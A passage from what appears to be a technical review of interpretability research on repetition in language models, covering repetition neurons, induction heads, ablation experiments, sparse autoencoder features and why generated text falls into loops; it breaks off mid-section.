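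Hiraoka and Inui also tried to cause repetition in 100 texts that did not repeat, by adding 1.0 to the activation of each selected neuron from the 51st token onward. Activating more neurons made more texts repeat, and the repetition neurons had a stronger effect than random ones. But activating random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, which Hiraoka and Inui attribute partly to unstable internal states. A disturbed model apparently tends to loop, so a neuron that causes repetition when activated is not necessarily specialized for it.

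The comparison with random neurons is some evidence that repetition neurons are specialized, but activating them also badly damages ordinary predictions. Activating 500 of them in Gemma-2B, or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, raised perplexity on ordinary text above 100. A fairer control would use random neurons whose activation harms ordinary predictions just as much.

One of their examples looks more like copying than a general breakdown. When they activated the neurons in a text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. Wang and colleagues had also independently found repetition neurons in machine translation. They used a different ranking, based on attribution scores, so the neurons are unlikely to be an artefact of Δ.

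### Why a good detector need not be the mechanism

Slonski applied his own ranking to in-context repetition in Pythia 1B. The best single neurons distinguished repeated tokens from other tokens with nearly 100% accuracy, as did his probes. The probes also detected some inexact repetition, such as when the blog post title "Top Destinations to Visit in Europe" reappears in a web address in lower case with hyphens between the words.

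These results are compatible with Hiraoka and Inui's more modest ones, because one neuron may be enough to detect repetition even though switching off hundreds leaves most loops intact. After an attention head finds the earlier copy, its output enters the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. A later neuron can therefore detect repetition very well without contributing to the copying. A unit may also separate repeated text just by tracking certainty, as residual coordinate 1668 seems to do.

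Slonski found a similar mismatch among attention heads. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, many heads attend only to earlier copies of the current token, and in later layers attention shifts to the token that followed those copies. The heads that match repeated tokens are often not the ones whose output best reveals the repetition. He suggests that a head specialized in matching loses much of the surrounding context, while the heads that best reveal repetition retain it. Ranking heads by how well their output reveals repetition would therefore tend to miss some that do the matching.

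His intervention is better evidence of a causal role. He pushed activations away from the probe directions, which raised the loss on repeated text from nearly zero to about 3, or a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token. The loss on other text rose too, which he attributes to names and common expressions that recur in ordinary writing. As with memorization, the intervention doesn't test any single neuron.

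At layer 11, more than half of the residual coordinates distinguished repeated text from other text with a Cohen's d of at least 1. Slonski doubts that the model uses so much of its representation for repetition alone, and notes that many of these coordinates also respond to other things. But even a single signal could produce this result if it were spread across many coordinates.

Suppose that repetition shifts the residual vector by a distance *c* along one direction, and that this direction has equal components in all *n* coordinates. Each coordinate then shifts by *c*/√*n*. If each has a standard deviation of σ within a group, its Cohen's d is

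$$d=\frac{c}{\sigma\sqrt n}$$

With *n* = 2,000, a shift of about 45σ would give every coordinate a d of 1. Each coordinate alone would be a poor detector, but if the coordinates vary independently, a probe that uses the whole direction would have a d of about 45 and make almost no errors. Many separating coordinates are therefore evidence that the shift is large, not that the model has many repetition signals.

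### Ablating repetition neurons and induction heads together

Repetition neurons can't copy text on their own, because they need attention heads to bring in information about the earlier text. The obvious candidates are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers in which induction heads and repetition neurons are most common. In Gemma-2B, both peak in the same two places, but induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the two distributions do not align strongly. These comparisons are weak evidence about whether the heads and neurons work together, since a head can influence a neuron in any later layer.

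Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the relationship by ablation, mainly in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They chose neurons by Δ, and heads by how much each attended to the earlier copies in random token sequences repeated four times. They examined the effect on in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained ten labelled sequences, such as "X H X H" with the label "Foo" and "Z E W F" with the label "Bar", followed by a new sequence to label.

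Doan and colleagues switched off either 250 repetition neurons in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers, or the top 3% of induction heads (31 of 1,024). The table shows the change, in percentage points, in recall, the share of patterned sequences that the model labels correctly.

| Pattern | Early neurons | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (XHXH) | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
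| Recursion (VDDD) | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Centre-embedding (XBVBX) | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Fruit, then animal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

The late neurons clearly matter for these tasks, and the early and middle ones matter much less. But switching off 250 neurons is a stronger intervention at some depths than at others. The late layers contain more of the neurons with a very high Δ, so the ablation there probably removes more activity. Few layers also remain after them to compensate for the loss.

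Part of the fall in recall may come from the model answering "Bar", the label for sequences without a pattern, more often. Such a shift would also explain why removing the induction heads improved recall for those sequences in all five tasks, by 3 to 38 points. In the repetition task, recall fell by 76.7 points for patterned sequences and rose by 14.5 for the others, so overall accuracy still fell substantially, by about 31 points.

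When Doan and colleagues removed the late neurons and the induction heads together, recall for patterned sequences fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. Removing equal numbers of random neurons and heads had almost no effect. They infer that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which drive the repeated output. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes repetition neurons as often working downstream of induction heads.

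The joint ablation doesn't establish this order. If the heads affected the output only through the neurons, fully ablating either would block that pathway, and ablating both would do no further damage. The extra damage means that the separate ablations left part of the pathway working, or that the heads and neurons also contribute by separate routes. A direct test would be to ablate the heads and check whether the neurons become less active. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that tracing activations would help confirm the roles they propose.

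Switching off the late neurons reduced the number of generated texts that looped by up to 40%, but it also impaired in-context learning (see the table). Switching off the middle neurons also reduced looping and left in-context learning mostly intact. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced looping, but removing more increased it again, and removing random heads also had some effect.

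Ablating the middle neurons also did less harm than ablating the late neurons in translation into English. Ablating the middle neurons changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by between −0.8 and +0.2, while ablating the late neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12.0. However, the share of distinct word pairs in the translations did not rise after the middle ablation, so this test supports the claim that the ablation does little harm, but not the claim that it reduces repetition.

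### Sparse autoencoder features

Since a single direction can affect a great many coordinates, it may be better to look for directions than for neurons. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second network, which learns to approximate each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Here *dⱼ* is the direction of feature *j* and *zⱼ* is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of seven Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B, each layer's autoencoder has about 64,000 features for 4,096 residual coordinates, and at most 50 or 100 features are active on a token. Training imposes this limit, and a feature's direction may involve every coordinate, so a sparse repetition feature is not in itself evidence that the model uses only a few units for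 repetition.

To find repetition features, Deng and colleagues collected texts in which the model had fallen into an endless loop. They selected the features whose activations increased most between a repeated token's first and last occurrences. This comparison controls for the token's identity, unlike Hiraoka and Inui's, whose two windows contain different words. It doesn't control for position, since the last occurrence is always later, but a selected feature stayed near zero throughout a response that did not repeat.

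They then changed the residual vector while the model was writing:

$$h'=h+\alpha d$$

Strengthening repetition features (positive α) made Qwen3-8B repeat itself where it normally wouldn't, and weakening them (negative α) reduced repetition on prompts that tended to cause it. The second result is more informative because activating random neurons can also cause repetition. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't describe steering random features for comparison.

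The features that Deng and colleagues selected from endless loops were also strongly active when a user asked the model to repeat a request, and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The researchers had expected harmless repetition to involve different features, but these features seem to represent repetition in general rather than a malfunction. This also fits Doan and colleagues' finding that removing repetition neurons damaged in-context learning.

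For this reason, Deng and colleagues used the features to create bad examples for reinforcement learning, instead of training the models to suppress them as they had done with features for unwanted languages. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model generates a group of answers and training favours those with higher scores. The researchers steered one answer in each group towards repetition. In three models, endless repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning, while results on other benchmarks were mixed. The method is useful, but it is weak evidence about where repetition is located in a model, because any reliable way of making a model repeat itself might supply equally good examples.

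*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find directions that encode repetition. The same survey cites this work as evidence that repetition has an internal representation and is not just a surface effect. The two autoencoder studies make it likely that a few directions can capture much of the repetition signal, although many neurons could still produce it.

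### Evidence from protein models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* that switching off specialized neurons often fails to reduce repetition. If a small set of these neurons caused repetition, switching them off should reliably reduce it. The models in the study write sequences of amino acids, not text, but they also get stuck, producing strings like AGAGAG or AAAAAA. The study's repetition score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the variety of amino acids, the variety of short fragments and the absence of long runs, so a higher score means less repetition.

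The researchers compared three interventions: switching off a small set of neurons, steering the model along a probe direction, and adding the average difference between the model's activations on low-repetition and high-repetition sequences. For the third, they matched the two groups of sequences by the confidence of AlphaFold's protein-structure predictions.

When ProtGPT2 generated proteins from scratch, it scored 0.728 without intervention and between 0.718 and 0.734 with neurons switched off, depending on which protein database supplied the comparison sequences. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Adding the average difference gave 0.824 to 0.845. In ESM-3, a model that fills in masked positions, switching off neurons moderately reduced repetition when the model generated from scratch. When it continued the beginning of a natural protein, the same method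 reduced repetition on one database but made the predicted structure less reliable.

The ProtGPT2 result is evidence against a small set of neurons that controls repetition, at least one that this selection method can find. It is not clear evidence that the signal is spread out, because the probe direction also combined many activations but scored only 0.722 to 0.735. The better result must therefore depend on more than the number of activations, and the matched comparison sequences may well explain part of it. Protein sequences also use an alphabet of only 20 amino acids, so the result may not carry over to text models.

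## Attention heads that copy from the context

Neurons can't fetch a word from earlier in the prompt, so copying depends on attention heads. Models have plenty of opportunity to use them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training collection, have already appeared in the preceding text, within a window of about 4,000 tokens. (Many of these are common words that a model could predict without copying.)

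The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction circuit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) described it, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied it in many more models. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head records the preceding token at each position. An induction head in a later layer uses these records to find and copy the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared.

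### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose the text so far is "A B C A B", so the model should predict C. A head in the first layer can match the current B with the B at position 2. But the model needs the token at position 3, and the residual vector there doesn't yet contain information about earlier tokens.

The previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position. Its queries and keys depend mainly on position, so each position attends to the one before it, whatever the tokens are. Its value carries the identity of that earlier token, which its output adds to the residual stream at the current position. If the token at position 3 is C and the one before it is B, position 3 then holds both C and a record of B.

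In a later layer, the induction head computes its queries and values from each position's own token, but its keys from the record of the predecessor:

| Position | Token | Query represents | Key represents | Value represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | nothing | A |
| 2 | B | B | A | B |
| 3 | C | C | B | C |
| 4 | A | A | C | A |
| 5 | B | B | A | B |

At position 4, the query represents A. Of the four visible positions, only position 2 has a matching key, so the head attends there and copies the value, B. This raises the logit of B, which is the correct next token. At position 5, the query represents B and matches the key at position 3, so the head copies C. At position 3, the query matches no visible key, because C has not occurred before.

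The same mechanism can be written as a product of matrices. Let *e*(*tⱼ*) be the part of the residual vector that represents the token at position *j*. The induction head's raw attention score between the current position *i* and an earlier position *j* then contains the term

$$e(t_i)^\top\,W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e(t_{j-1})$$

The matrix *W*_OV^prev combines the value and output weights of the previous-token head, and maps the token at *j* − 1 to what the head writes at *j*. *W*_QK combines the query and key weights of the induction head, and compares what was written at *j* with the current token. If the product is large for identical tokens and small for different ones, the score is high wherever the token at *j* − 1 matches the current token. The weights only have to compare tokens, so the circuit works on an unfamiliar sequence such as "copper lamp river seven violet" as well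 as on a familiar phrase. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the other through its keys.

A match also has to compete with every other visible position. If the matching position has a raw score of *s* and the other *n* − 1 positions have a score of 0, softmax gives the match a share of

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n-1}$$

If an attention head gives the position it should copy from a score of 5 and every other position a score of 0, the softmax puts 98% of the attention on that position when there are four positions, but only 13% when there are 1,000. To reach 98% with 1,000 positions, the score would have to be about 11. A head that copies well in a short text may therefore copy poorly in a long one.

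### The induction score

To find induction heads, researchers usually show the model a random sequence of *N* tokens twice and measure where each head attends during the second copy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score as

$$I=\frac{a_{N+1,\,2}+a_{N+2,\,3}+\dots+a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where *a* with subscripts *i* and *j* is the attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The token at position *i* first appeared at *i* − *N*, so *i* − *N* + 1 is the position that followed it.

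For "A B C A B C", *N* is 3 and the sum covers positions 4 and 5. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention at position 4 to position 2, and 0.7 of its attention at position 5 to position 3, its score is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives those positions 1/4 and 1/5, so it scores 0.225. Such a short sequence is a poor test, so Bajaj and colleagues used *N* = 1,000, where evenly spread attention scores about 0.0007.

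Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found at least one head with a score between 0.87 and 0.98 in each of eight small models. Bajaj and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the average score was between 0.26 and 0.54 and most heads in a model had similar scores. In those models, the score ranks the heads but does not clearly separate a small group from the rest.

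The score also doesn't measure what a head does with the token it attends to. A head could score almost 1 and write nothing useful to the residual stream. Like Cohen's d for neurons, the induction score only identifies candidates.

### Causal evidence in small and large models

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. This benefit increased abruptly early in training, at about the same time as induction heads formed. To test whether the heads caused the increase, they changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous position. One-layer models, which normally can't form an induction circuit, then showed the abrupt increase too.

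Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models after training. In models without feed-forward blocks, induction heads accounted for most of the benefit from context. But for large models, they relied on attention patterns and the timing of the increase in this benefit, so that evidence was correlational.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated attention heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing the 1% to 3% of heads that best matched repeated text lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near the level of random guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples in the prompt. Removing random heads did much less harm. In a separate experiment, they blocked only the attention links that make up the induction pattern.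 This tests the mechanism more directly because the rest of the head keeps working.

Bajaj and colleagues tested copying directly. They gave models ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by its repetition, and left the last repetition for the model to write. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally went on to the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability fell from 0.97 to 0 without 50 of its induction heads and rose to 1.00 without 50 random heads.

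The difference disappeared when they removed 100 heads. Llama's probability fell to 0.12 without induction heads and 0.21 without random heads, and Qwen did worse without the random heads. Removing 50 heads therefore provides good evidence that induction heads matter for copying, but removing 100 causes damage too general to be informative.

In another experiment, Bajaj and colleagues listed 500 words in random order and then repeated a single word from the middle. Llama-3.1-8B assigned a probability of only 0.1% to the word that had followed it in the list, less than the 0.2% expected from a random guess among the 500. Gemma-2-9b assigned the highest probability, 7.1%. Evidently, one matching word is rarely enough to make these models copy the word that came after it.

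Removing 100 induction heads reduced Gemma's probability of copying from 7.1% to 0.2%, but removing 100 random heads instead also reduced it, to 0.5%. In the other models, removing random heads made copying more likely. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, for instance, it raised the probability from about 4% to 6.9%, while removing induction heads lowered it to 1.4%. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally counteract copying. If so, the effect of removing a head doesn't depend only on whether that head copies.

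### Removing the previous-token heads

If the account of the circuit is correct, removing the previous-token heads should stop the copying even with the induction heads intact. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The prompts were 2,000 random sequences of 256 tokens, each ending in a token that had appeared once before. Xu counted how often the model's top prediction was the token that had followed that first appearance.

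Xu chose induction heads that gave the correct position at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would. The threshold for previous-token heads was 100 times. The table shows the accuracy after each ablation, with the number of removed heads in brackets.

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3) | 0.00% (8) | 4.40% |
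| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3) | 0.00% (9) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4) | 0.30% (8) | 1.30% |

This is the predicted result, and in Pythia 1B the two groups have no heads in common. But the intact models rarely copied in this test, which fits the finding that one matching token is weak evidence. OLMo 1B copied correctly in only 20 of 2,000 sequences, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy much. In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the copying.

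The random-head control has two weaknesses. Xu gives identical control figures for both ablations, although one removed three or four heads and the other eight or nine, so the previous-token heads may not have had their own control. The result can also depend heavily on which random heads are removed. In a related test with a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, nine random choices produced accuracies from 0.65% to 36.05%, and some made the model copy several times as often as it did before ablation. The experiment supports the link between previous-token heads and copying, but a convincing control would need many random sets of heads.

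### Copying words and concepts

The induction circuit copies one token at a time, although a word often consists of several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) describes a parallel route. Token induction heads copy the literal next token, while concept induction heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word, where the residual vector can represent the whole word, and copy that representation.

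Ablating token induction heads stops models from copying nonsense sequences, but the models often paraphrase meaningful text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Concept induction heads matter for tasks such as translating a word. Feucht and colleagues patched the output of these heads from one prompt into another and found that it represented a word's meaning independently of the language.

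An induction score measured on random tokens could easily miss a concept induction head, because random sequences contain few meaningful multi-token words. A model can still reproduce the content of a text after its token induction heads are ablated, so an exact-match test would overstate how much copying the ablation stopped.

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) gives another example of copying that depends on more than a token's identity. Saying that someone will go to "France or Spain or Germany or France" is normally redundant, but the repetition makes sense if an earlier sentence links one mention of France to a physics course and the other to a mathematics course. Larger models repeat "France" in this case but not after a plain list of countries.

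Boguraev and colleagues tested what the model had stored with each mention by patching that mention's internal representation into a sentence where "France" was ambiguous. Patching in the mention linked to physics made "physics" a more likely continuation, and patching in the other made "math" more likely. They conclude that induction heads attend selectively to representations that include this context. The value a head copies can therefore contain more than the single letter in the A B C example.

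### Heads that compensate for one another

Removing attention heads one at a time can make them seem much less important than they are. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one training run, four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code word. Removing them individually lowered accuracy from 84.3% to between 59.6% and 83.1%. These losses add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 69 points, to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy.

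Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found the same kind of redundancy in GPT-2 Small. Wang started with the weights, and calculated how strongly each component's output could reach each later component:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here *W* is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream, and *R* is the matrix through which a later component reads from it. The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *C* is high if the later component reads mostly from the directions in which the earlier one writes. For randomly oriented matrices, the average of *C*² is one divided by the number of residual coordinates, or 1/768 in GPT-2 Small.

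Wang linked heads that had unusually strong connections to each other and used a standard algorithm to divide them into groups. One group contained 30 of the model's 144 heads, including all five that best fit the induction pattern. It also contained a previous-token head with the strongest K-composition link to each of those five.

Wang then tested copying on sequences of 128 random tokens shown twice. The copying gain is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second. It was 12.4 for the intact model. To remove a head, Wang replaced its output with a constant average.

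| Heads removed from GPT-2 Small | Number | Copying gain lost | Lost with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Previous-token head and other heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

(The last column gives the median of five random sets.)

The previous-token head has strong connections, but removing it alone reduces copying by only 1.9%. Removing the other 24 heads reduces copying by 13.5%, and removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%. Most likely, some of the 24 can also pass on the previous token, so copying continues as long as either source remains.

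The induction heads show the opposite pattern. Removing them causes a 60.8% drop and removing the other 25 heads causes a 72.9% drop, for a total above 100%. This is expected of components that work in sequence, because breaking the path at either end stops much of the same copying. Ablation effects can therefore add up to too little or too much, depending on how the parts are connected.

In GPT-2-medium, removing the five best induction heads reduced the copying gain by only 4.7%, while removing their whole group of 47 heads reduced it by 93.4%. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by about 2%. A researcher who tested only the five best heads would conclude that they hardly matter.

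The results for other models are less clear. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads eliminated 64% to 97% of the gain, so the effect of removing the group is weak evidence that those particular heads matter. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, too many to locate the effect precisely. Even in GPT-2 Small, removing the group raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. Some of this increase is expected because ordinary text also contains repetition.

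Heads that can replace one another may still depend on the same input. Wang identified two directions in the residual stream that many heads use and that mainly carry information about position. Deleting these two directions from GPT-2 Small removed 92.3% of the copying gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. But it also made perplexity on ordinary text about five times as high, and the damage was far greater in the Pythia models, so these directions evidently matter for much more than copying.

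Which heads do the copying also depends on training. Xu trained the small code-word model six times from different random starting points, and the method identified a different set of heads each time, some in the first layer and others near the end of the model. Godey and Artzi gave models an extra output component that can point directly to an earlier token. These models rely on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the new component performs part of those heads' function.

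### Feed-forward blocks and neurons that support copying

The induction circuit needs only attention heads, but feed-forward blocks can also affect copying. Saldaña Ulloa removed the top-scoring induction head from several small models and compared the effect with removing 24 random heads one at a time. The effect was clear in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak in the GPT-2 models, even though their top heads also had high induction scores. The GPT-2 result agrees with Wang's finding that the best heads in GPT-2-medium are largely replaceable.

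Saldaña Ulloa also removed the feed-forward block from the same layer, which affected copying at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, the measure of copying changed by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven, because a block contains many neurons and does much more than support copying. Still, it shows that a head with a large effect isn't necessarily the only important component in its layer.

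Wang notes that attention and feed-forward blocks in Pythia models run in parallel and receive the same input. A feed-forward block therefore can't process what the induction head in its own layer has just copied. The block in Pythia-70M must affect copying in another way, perhaps by changing what later layers receive.

Wang looked for individual neurons that support copying by ranking all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small by the strength of their connections to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 cost only 0.6% of the copying gain, and removing the top 300 cost 3.4%. Removing the top 1,000 cost 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Their contribution is real, but so widely spread that removing any one of them would probably have no visible effect. (This ranking covers neurons that feed the induction heads, and says nothing about repetition neurons that receive their output.)

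Ablating neurons one at a time therefore misses redundant ones, as it does with heads, and testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2 Small has about 679 million pairs of neurons, and Wang's results suggest that far more than two neurons would have to be ablated together.

Researchers therefore have to choose which components to remove together. Wang used connections in the weights and Xu used attention patterns, but a method that allows each component only one role can miss important ones. In Pythia 410M, one head attends mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the position an induction head would attend to. Classifying it by its main pattern would exclude it from the induction heads, yet removing it alone halved the model's copying accuracy. Xu had to remove 11 heads, including this one, before copying stopped completely.

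## Why generated text falls into loops

When a language model generates text, each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next one. A model that can copy from a prompt can therefore also copy its own output. If it writes the same line twice, it may write it a third time and then keep repeating it indefinitely. One Pythia model, for example, repeated the line "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download" over and over.

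Once a language model starts repeating text, the probability that it will generate the same text again rises rapidly with each copy. Jin Xu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022, according to the survey of resource consumption by Zhang and colleagues.

Suppose that the repeated line has ten tokens. If the model gives each copied token a probability of 0.9, the probability of another complete copy is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 0.99 per token it is 90%, and at 0.999 it is 99%. Even with random sampling, such a loop may never end. If the chance of leaving is 1/2 after the first copy and halves with every further copy, the chance that the model never leaves is

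$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx 0.29$$

Greedy decoding stays in the loop for as long as the copied token is the most probable one at every step.

Induction heads could produce this rise. If *m* earlier copies each contain a matching position with a raw attention score of *s*, and the other *n* − *m* visible positions have a score of 0, the matches together receive a share of

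$$\frac{m\,e^s}{m\,e^s+n-m}$$

Suppose *s* is 5 and a 20-token line starts repeating after 200 tokens of other text. The matching positions get 40% of the head's attention with one earlier copy, 72% with five and 84% with twenty. They all hold the same next token, so the head copies that token more strongly with each repeat. This calculation shows what an induction head could do, but not that induction heads cause the loops models actually fall into.

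### Induction heads that dominate the output

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argue that they do. (Shuxun Wang, the first author, withdrew the preprint in December 2025.) Their "toxicity" is the tendency of induction heads to drown out the other heads. They split the attention heads' contribution to the logits into a part from induction heads and a part from all other heads, and compare the lengths of the two vectors:

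$$\tau_t\propto\frac{\lVert l_{\text{ind}}\rVert}{\lVert l_{\text{ind}}\rVert+\lVert l_{\text{other}}\rVert}$$

They tracked this ratio in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over 512 generated tokens. It rose sharply when the model was asked to repeat a token 512 times, and stayed relatively low on two question-answering benchmarks. The entropy of the predictions also fell much faster when the ratio was at least 0.65 (a reported decay rate of 1.7) than when it was below 0.5 (0.3).

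The ratio is a rough measure of influence. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which contain the repetition neurons. It also ignores the direction of the contributions. A head that added 10 to every logit would make its vector much longer without changing any probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The intervention by Wang and colleagues is more informative. They divided each induction head's output by log(*t* + 2) at generation step *t* and left the other heads unchanged. This reduces the output to 40% of its normal size at step 10 and to 16% at step 512, where a ratio of 0.65 would fall to 0.23 if nothing else changed. Ordinary generation suffered little, with perplexity rising from 2.21 to 2.25.

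Its effect on repetition is hard to tell. Wang and colleagues write that the model now followed requested counts accurately up to 512, but their table lists only 118.9 repetitions for a request of 512. Dividing by *t* gave 186.7, and halving the outputs throughout failed to control the repetition. These figures don't fit a simple dominance account. On that account, dividing by *t* should have shortened the repetition more than dividing by the logarithm, because at step 100 it leaves 1% of a head's output rather than 22%.

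A deeper problem is that the task tells the model to repeat a token, so one would expect strong induction heads when it complies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic copying tasks they used to identify the heads may not reflect natural repetition. They also don't report rescaling other heads by the same amount for comparison. When Doan and colleagues ablated induction heads, this did reduce unrequested loops, but only up to a point. So induction heads probably contribute to many loops, but a model can also loop without most of them.

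### Prompted and spontaneous loops

Experiments on Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters suggest that there are at least two kinds of loop. The experiments used prompts that required the model to copy, as well as ordinary passages from the Pile. Every copying prompt led to repetition, as did 98.9% of the ordinary passages in the smallest model, 82.5% in the middle one and 83.1% in the largest. The repeated unit averaged about 25 tokens in the two larger models, while the smallest produced very short cycles.

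Prompted repetition and spontaneous loops develop at different times in training. Prompted repetition depends on attention heads that gradually specialize in copying, whereas spontaneous loops appear early and have no clearly defined circuit. If spontaneous loops occur before the copying heads have specialized, those heads can't cause the earliest loops.

With a copying prompt, the model's confidence starts low and rises sharply around the second cycle, while a few heads become strongly active. In a spontaneous loop, confidence is high from the early cycles, and activity is spread over many heads. The difference shrinks as the loop continues, with confidence high in both cases and the heads' activity leveling off or declining even in spontaneous loops.

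In spontaneous loops, attention also goes disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. One interpretation is that the model repeats itself because it can't retrieve anything relevant from the context. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that models repeat earlier text when they are uncertain how to continue. This proposal seems to conflict with the high confidence in the early cycles. Both can be true if the uncertainty comes just before the loop and disappears once the model has something to repeat, but measurements from inside the loop can't show whether this happens.

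Random sampling also affects prompted and spontaneous loops differently. Top-*p* sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*, so a higher *p* allows more variety. The model repeated the "Mortal Kombat" line from a copying prompt identically at *p* = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. When a prompt already contained several cycles, prompted loops stayed close to the greedy output even at high *p*. Spontaneous loops varied much more in what they repeated.

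The division between the two kinds isn't sharp. The 70-million-parameter model relied on the same two heads for both, and the results for the largest model are less reliable because the experimenters ran it at reduced numerical precision. The evidence about heads also comes from their activity, and activity spread across many heads could still come from a circuit of interchangeable heads, like the group of 47 whose removal stopped copying in GPT-2-medium.

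### Repetition in the training data

An explanation in terms of heads leaves open why training produces a model that loops at all. Fu and colleagues (2021) looked for the answer in the statistics of language. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, summarizes their argument, which concerns words with a high inflow:

$$\text{inflow}(w)=\sum_v P(w\mid v)$$

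The sum runs over every word *v* that could come before *w*, and counts rare and common words equally. If "Kong" always follows "Hong", this pair adds 1 to the inflow of "Kong", however seldom a text mentions Hong Kong. Inflow therefore differs from frequency. Generation can reach a high-inflow word from many other words, so it keeps returning to that word. If the next word depended only on the current one, a greedy model that returned to a word would repeat the same path. A transformer uses much more context, so returning to a word is not enough to cause a loop.

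Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on subsets of five datasets, sorted by how repetitive the text was, and found that models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetition. To show that repetition in the data caused this, they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training. They also refined the inflow account. One remedy for loops merges high-inflow word pairs into single units. Merging only the pairs that were also repetitive worked as well as merging all of them, while merging an equally large random selection of high-inflow pairs did not.

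This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, because Li and colleagues changed the training and measured the result. It is also compatible with an explanation based on copying heads. Training on repetitive text encourages a model to learn to copy, and attention heads can do the copying. Blocking attention to repeated words during training interferes with this learning. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that architecture and model size may contribute, and that no one had measured how much.

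### A census of fixed points

Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models with a very simple test. It begins with two random tokens, takes the model's most probable next token, discards the oldest token and repeats the process with the new pair:

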